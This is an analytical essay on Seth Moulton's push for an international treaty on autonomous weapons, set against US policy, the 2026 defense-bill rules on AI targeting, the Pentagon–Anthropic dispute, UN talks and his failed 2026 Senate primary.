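China says it supports a ban. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, it was the only major military power to endorse the campaign against killer robots, in 2018, and it later explained that it wanted to ban their use but not their development. China also defines the weapons very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed among their basic features that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could honour the ban and still field nearly every autonomous weapon it might find useful.

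The clearest agreement so far came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This applies Moulton's first principle to a single weapon. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons anyway. If so, the two leaders gave up very little. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats the agreement as only a starting point, since AI could also enter early-warning and command systems. A president might then make the final decision based on a false alarm from software. The statement is not binding and provides for no inspections, so it is only modest evidence that China would accept a treaty on weapons it actually wants.

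### Four model treaties and a robot with a switch

To illustrate the danger, Moulton described to GBH a scenario in which someone gives Vladimir Putin a robot that kills Ukrainian soldiers while limiting harm to civilians. If Putin turned off one switch, Moulton said, the robot would "kill everything in its path".

The Future of Defense Task Force named three treaties as models without choosing among them, and Moulton later added a fourth, the ban on blinding lasers. The four treaties work in quite different ways.

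| Treaty | What it requires | How other states learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | Armies must protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, whatever weapons they use | Mainly through investigations after the event |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All members give up chemical weapons and destroy their stocks | Members declare their facilities, and inspectors visit military and industrial sites |
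| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states may keep nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament; all other members forgo them | Inspectors account for nuclear material in the states without weapons |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Members give up lasers designed to cause permanent blindness | The protocol provides for no inspections |

Rules like the Geneva Conventions would allow Putin to own both the robot and the switch, but using the robot to attack indiscriminately would be illegal, as it is today. Investigators could study the victims and the wreckage, but they would probably need the robot's records, which Russia would hold, to tell a deliberate order from a malfunction. A new treaty could require armies to keep such records but could not make a hostile government hand them over during a war.

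A treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention would have to outlaw the robot itself. Chemical weapons inspectors can take samples because nerve agents leave traces, and the chemical industry helped design the inspections. According to DefenseScoop, Moulton wanted similar help from technology companies. Inspectors could count the robots, examine their weapons and check that each had a radio link to an operator, but they could not tell from the outside whether a robot needed the operator's permission or whether its restraint was on. Even if Russia let them read the software, it could install a different version after they left.

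Even inspections of physical stocks have not prevented cheating. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. The National Intelligence University's *The Future of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023) lists the chemical regime among those "under pressure".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the least suitable model. Under a similar agreement, a few powers could keep autonomous weapons while everyone else gave them up, and Russia would expect to be among those few and keep its own. Nuclear inspectors also rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone with a copy of the targeting software can make another. Governments might track the most advanced computer chips, but a small drone does not need them to recognise a target.

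The ban on blinding lasers comes closest to what Moulton wants. States adopted it before armies had used the weapon widely, and China, Russia and the United States all joined. A similar protocol could forbid any weapon designed with a mode for ignoring civilians. The switch for that mode would be evidence of the design, though engineers could label it a test setting. Moulton told The Cipher Brief that blinding lasers are fairly easy to make and that armies still do not use them. But armies have plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier, so they lose little by not using lasers. If unrestrained robots bring the large advantage that Moulton describes, armies will lose much more by giving them up, and a ban without inspections will be much less secure.

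### What Washington was doing in 2023

Moulton told Fox News in 2023 that "it doesn't feel like we're even working on" an international agreement. But the State Department had launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague on 16 February that year. It called on governments to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to review the legality of new weapons, to test them properly, and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the revised text of that November left this out. By the end of the year, more than 40 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

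Moulton was therefore wrong if he meant that the United States was doing nothing about international norms, but right that it was not working on a treaty. The declaration creates no legal duties and does not require a person to approve each attack. At the Geneva talks in March 2023, the United States opposed a binding treaty and joined several allies in proposing draft articles based on existing law.

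This was a deliberate policy, though Moulton described it as neglect. The Nation (2023) reported in December that a coalition of diplomats and activists was seeking a binding ban while officials at the State and Defense Departments argued for developing the weapons rapidly. Moulton's first obstacle was therefore in Washington, where his own party held the administration.

In its March 2022 scorecard, Moulton's own Future of Defense Task Force (2022) generously graded the treaty "Starting Implementation", which it defined as a significant effort to begin putting a recommendation into law. As evidence it cited the Pentagon's ethical guidelines, new European Union rules that were still a proposal and exempted military systems, and a non-binding UNESCO resolution that 193 countries had adopted. None of the three committed any government to negotiate a treaty on weapons.

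### Campaigners and defenders of existing law

Campaigners for a ban share Moulton's first principle but defend it on more practical grounds. Human Rights Watch's *Robots Aren't Better Soldiers than Humans* (2020) warns of an accountability gap if a fully autonomous weapon kills people unlawfully, because its programmers, its manufacturer and the soldiers who deployed it might all escape liability. The group also objects to letting machines make life-and-death decisions in policing and border control. Moulton's plan is milder. He wants to limit what the weapons may do while the country continues to "charge ahead" on military AI, as Fox News Radio put it.

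Others think the laws of war are enough. NSCAI, the commission on AI and national security that Congress created in 2018, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report. It held that armies could use these weapons lawfully if they were properly tested and a human commander authorised their use. It also saw no practical way to verify a ban and expected Russia and China not to keep their promises. The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further in a 2020 op-ed in The Boston Globe, arguing that autonomous weapons might protect civilians better than soldiers do, if they worked alongside soldiers rather than replacing them.

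Arkin's argument is awkward for Moulton, who also believes that AI could reduce civilian casualties. If a machine becomes better than a tired 19-year-old at telling fighters from civilians, requiring the 19-year-old's approval might lead to more deaths. Moulton would then have to defend the requirement on moral grounds alone, or argue, as the campaigners do, that someone must be answerable for a killing.

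The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* starts from a strategic argument similar to Moulton's but reaches the opposite conclusion. It warns that a ban would make it harder for law-abiding nations to defend themselves. Moulton thinks those nations will limit themselves anyway and should get something in return.

Which of them is right depends on the rule. Moulton has the better case on a promise not to program weapons to ignore the laws of war, because the United States would give up nothing it could lawfully use. The case is weaker for a promise that a person will approve every attack, because the United States would have to give up the automatic modes of air defences it already relies on and could not reliably tell whether China had done the same.

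## The autonomous weapons rules of 2025 and 2026 and Moulton's part in them

For years Congress mainly asked the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the Congressional Research Service also points to a section of the defense act for 2025 that requires a yearly report, through 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. In the summer of 2026 both chambers began drafting rules on how the military may use such weapons. Moulton had been asking for limits since 2019, but he seems to have had little part in writing these rules.

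### Moulton's record since 2023

Moulton was still asking for a treaty in 2025. On 25 June, he read out passages from his Boston Globe op-ed at a hearing on AI held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records him saying that domestic norms were not enough and that the country had to reach "a Geneva convention-like agreement" limiting what its adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". He was much less worried about Americans. "You are all doing that on your own", he told the witnesses, who included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. "The concern is China."

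Moulton asked Thomas Mahnken, the president of a defence think tank, which norms should be non-negotiable. "We are so far from that at this point", Mahnken answered, because he thought nobody knew how AI would develop. Moulton then asked for first steps instead. He repeated that the United States had to win the race because it would be hard "to regulate from behind". Mahnken suggested that the United States lead its allies towards a democratic approach. Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the United States first had to know what it wanted on strategic stability, lethal autonomy and AI far more intelligent than people.

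Moulton wants to write the rules early, while the United States has leverage, but Mahnken doubted that anyone yet knew enough to write them. His objection is stronger against a limit on superintelligence, which depends on forecasts, than against a rule about who approves an attack, which could apply to weapons that armies already own.

Moulton sent Jack Clark the same question in writing. Clark (2025) replied that September in *Questions for the Record*. He wanted a human in the loop for high-risk decisions, and tied the need for human oversight in national security work to "the present state of the technology's development". Moulton had also asked how the United States could establish such norms, and Clark proposed tighter export controls on AI chips, faster adoption of AI by national security agencies, and permanent legal authority for the federal office that tests AI models. The United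 States could do all of this without negotiating with anyone, although Clark argued that the export controls would preserve its bargaining position. His advice follows the order of the Task Force's first two recommendations, and like the Task Force, he did not say when the bargaining should start.

There is less to report from the Armed Services Committee, where Moulton could have put limits into law. In June 2026 the committee debated around 900 amendments to the defense act for fiscal 2027. The Office of Rep. Seth Moulton's *Moulton Votes No on NDAA Passage in House Armed Services Committee* (2026) lists five provisions he secured:

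- a report on the cost of the war in Iran
- money for a helicopter engine
- money for MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- a new name for an Army base
- quarterly reports on how operations elsewhere affect readiness in the Pacific

None of them concerns AI, but the list is only a selection, so he may have done other work on the subject that he left out.

His senior post on the Strategic Forces subcommittee also gave him a natural opening to raise AI in nuclear command. *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others* (Salem, 2026) describes an amendment of his, but it asked for a briefing on the workforce that builds nuclear warheads.

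He then voted against the whole bill. He objected to its size, to the war in Iran and to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's leadership, and he called it "strategically stupid" to invest in new technology without giving up the old. That last complaint comes almost directly from the 2020 report. His statement did not mention that the bill contained the House committee's new rules on AI in targeting.

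### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Those rules followed a public fight over who sets the limits on military AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic said the military was already using its Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

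On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court denied the company's motion for a stay. According to the Congressional Research Service, that denial undid the injunction.

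There was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about what it would be allowed to do in the future. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds. A supplier that accepts the phrase leaves the decision to the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09.

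Anthropic's refusal resembles Moulton's first principle, that no AI should make life-or-death decisions without a human, but the company gave a different reason. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them. Better models would remove Amodei's objection but not Moulton's, which is that nobody makes a moral decision when a machine kills by itself.

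The dispute is awkward for Moulton's case for a treaty, which assumes that the United States will restrain its AI weapons whatever its rivals do. Eight months after he told the witnesses that they were following the norms on their own, the government punished Anthropic, which one of them had co-founded, for insisting on a restraint. This does not prove that the Pentagon planned to field the weapons Anthropic had ruled out. One can also hold that elected officials, rather than a contractor, should set such limits, but an official who takes that view still has to say what the limits are.

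Moulton does not appear to have taken a public position on the dispute. Senator Ed Markey, whom he was then trying to unseat, wrote to Hegseth on the day of Trump's order and called the Pentagon's threats against the company "a chilling abuse of government power" (Office of Sen. Ed Markey, 2026).

### What the two committees wrote in June 2026

Liang links the wave of Senate bills that followed to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. One of the sponsors was Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who had served on Moulton's Task Force in 2020, before joining the Senate.

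The House Armed Services Committee approved the shorter text, which would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 from weapons to software that helps plan attacks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the guidelines would cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including those that develop targets or recommend engagements.

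Bryan Clark, who had questioned Moulton and Banks about the Manhattan Project in 2020, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The Pentagon had used a lot of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He said that many planners with different expertise normally work on a strike and check one another, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favoured oversight but worried that the restrictions would not loosen fast enough as the technology improved.

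The House text addresses a problem that Moulton's first principle does not cover. If software lists 200 buildings and an officer approves each one after a few seconds' look, a human has made every life-or-death decision, as the principle requires, but the software has largely chosen the targets. The weakness of the House text is that it leaves the Pentagon to decide how to address this. Liang calls it sparer and more deferential than the Senate version.

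The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Much of the draft came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. The draft also included large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as ensuring that humans keep authority over lethal force.

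The draft would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and comply with the laws of war. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

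This falls short of Moulton's first principle. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", but nobody would have to approve each attack. The committee, which did not intend a ban, urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robots and autonomous systems.

The rule comes closer to Moulton's second principle, that nobody should program AI to ignore the laws protecting civilians. Moulton had imagined a robot with a switch that turned off its restraint. Under the rule, an American robot like this would have to comply with the laws of war and keep records of how it chose its targets, so investigators might be able to tell whether someone had flipped the switch. The rule would apply only to American weapons, not to Putin's, which Moulton was worried about.

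The draft fully meets the first principle for nuclear weapons, because it would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed also forbidding the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not do so, and software could still shape what a president was asked to approve.

### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 16 July as H.R. 9729, seems closest to Moulton's views, but he was not an original sponsor. The four original sponsors were the Democrats Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee and the Republican Tom Barrett. In June, Barrett had tried to attach limits on AI to the House defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment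 provided for reports on waivers, and these reports would describe the weapon, its safeguards and the mission.

Beyer said in a statement quoted by Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* that no machine should ever have "the power to decide to kill a human being on its own". His bill is less strict. It would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force involving an autonomous or AI-enabled system. Any decision to use such a system with the intention of killing would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so oversight alone would be enough. The requirement also applies to the decision to use the system, which a commander may make once for a mission with many attacks.

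A stricter clause would apply for the first five years. It requires a commander or operator to verify "any target" with a secondary source or with data that AI did not exclusively generate. If a commander sends out a drone to hunt for rocket launchers for an hour, the decision to launch it probably satisfies the oversight clause, but somebody must still verify any launcher the drone finds. The bill does not specify when, though a check after the strike would be pointless. If the check has to come first, the drone must wait for a person, and the United States would temporarily have something close to Moulton's first principle. After five years, only the looser rule would apply.

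The bill does not deal with how engineers program the weapons, so it adds little to his second principle.

It does include the exception for air defence that a workable rule needs. The duties would not apply to American missile defence systems, or to other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces, so a crew could leave a Patriot in automatic mode during a missile attack. But the exemption covers a missile defence system no matter what it shoots at. The duty to name a responsible commander would therefore not have applied to the batteries that killed three allied aircrew in 2003, although the directive would still apply to them.

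Within a year the Pentagon would also have to report how far the new procedures had delayed or prevented the use of force. The report would provide some evidence of how much human control slows the use of force, an effect Moulton has never estimated.

### The president's memorandum and the unfinished act

On 5 June, the day the House committee approved its bill, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that includes an order for the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Whether the new directive meets Moulton's principles depends on what the Pentagon writes. The House bill would specify what the directive must cover. The Senate bill would put the human judgment requirement and the review process into law, so that no new version could drop them. If neither bill becomes law, the Pentagon only has to notify Congress of what it changed.

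In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the defense act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests the act had not yet become law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the act.

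### The United States at the UN talks

A treaty would have to be negotiated outside Congress. Since 2023, a group that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been responsible for drafting elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, which may or may not be binding. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia can block a text alone.

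Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 2025 more than 150 states backed a resolution urging the Geneva group to finish its work. The United States and Russia voted against it. Two years earlier the United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Russia opposed.

Moulton has always presented China and Russia as the countries that need persuading, but by the end of 2025 the United States was voting with Russia against the resolution. The resolution would not have bound anyone, and a vote against it does not rule out every treaty. Still, Moulton had to persuade his own government first, and it was even further from his position than it had been under Biden, a fellow Democrat. In 2023 the Biden administration had at least offered other governments a political declaration in place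 of a treaty.

### AI in the 2026 Senate primary

Moulton, 47, challenged the 80-year-old Markey mainly on age, and used AI as an example. In July, he told Cambridge Day (2026) that he doubted voters looked at the Senate's octogenarians and thought "they're going to figure out AI". In the final debate, he called for age limits in Congress (Sherman, Henry-Seymore and colleagues, 2026, *Fact-checking Ed Markey and Seth Moulton's final debate in Massachusetts Democratic primary*).

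When asked in a debate whether he used platforms such as Claude or ChatGPT in his work, Markey replied that he used "whatever is inside of my iPhone or my iPad" (Fortune, 2026). Moulton said that not understanding the basics of AI "should be disqualifying for a U.S. Senator" and made an advertisement out of the exchange.

The answer shows that Markey was unfamiliar with the products, but it is poor evidence about whether he could regulate them. In 2023 he and three House members had proposed a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and in June 2026 the Senate committee put such a ban into its draft. Markey therefore had a more concrete legislative result on military AI than Moulton. He also had many domestic proposals. *The Fight for Serious AI Regulation Just Won a Big Victory* (Nichols, 2026), an opinion piece favourable to Markey, describes bills to stop employers from relying mainly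 on automated systems to hire and fire, and to let people appeal to a human when AI affects their access to health care.

Moulton himself proposed letting the states regulate AI first. He told Cambridge Day that federal rules were the long-term goal but that states needed room to experiment. He had said much the same at the June 2025 hearing, when Congress was about to vote on a bill that he feared would stop states from regulating AI. State experiments are a sensible way to learn about chatbots and social media, but they have no bearing on autonomous weapons because states cannot set the Army's rules for when a drone may fire.

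Each campaign accused the other candidate of a financial conflict. Markey's side attacked Moulton over investments in defence contractors, including an AI firm that works with the Army. Moulton replied in a debate that the holdings were legal, disclosed and his wife's, and that linking them to his committee seat was sexist, according to Winchester News (2026). His reply leaves open whether a congressman who wants the Pentagon to buy more AI should have a household interest in a company that sells it, though he was already arguing publicly for more Pentagon AI spending by early 2019.

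The charge against Markey concerned Commonwealth Together, a political action committee backing him. Sludge (2026) reported that its largest donor was Public First Action, a nonprofit financed by Anthropic. Markey's defence of Anthropic in February made the connection look worse, but he had begun working on AI and nuclear weapons three years earlier. Outside groups spent more in support of Moulton overall. One spent at least $5.4 million on his behalf, compared with $2.2 million from Commonwealth Together for Markey.

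A Senate seat would have given Moulton a vote on whether to approve the treaty, which he did not have when he first proposed it. Yet he did not mention the treaty when Cambridge Day asked him about AI, and it seems to have played little or no part in his campaign, which promised "winning the AI race" while protecting children, the economy and local communities. Markey won the primary on 1 September by about 65 per cent to 35.
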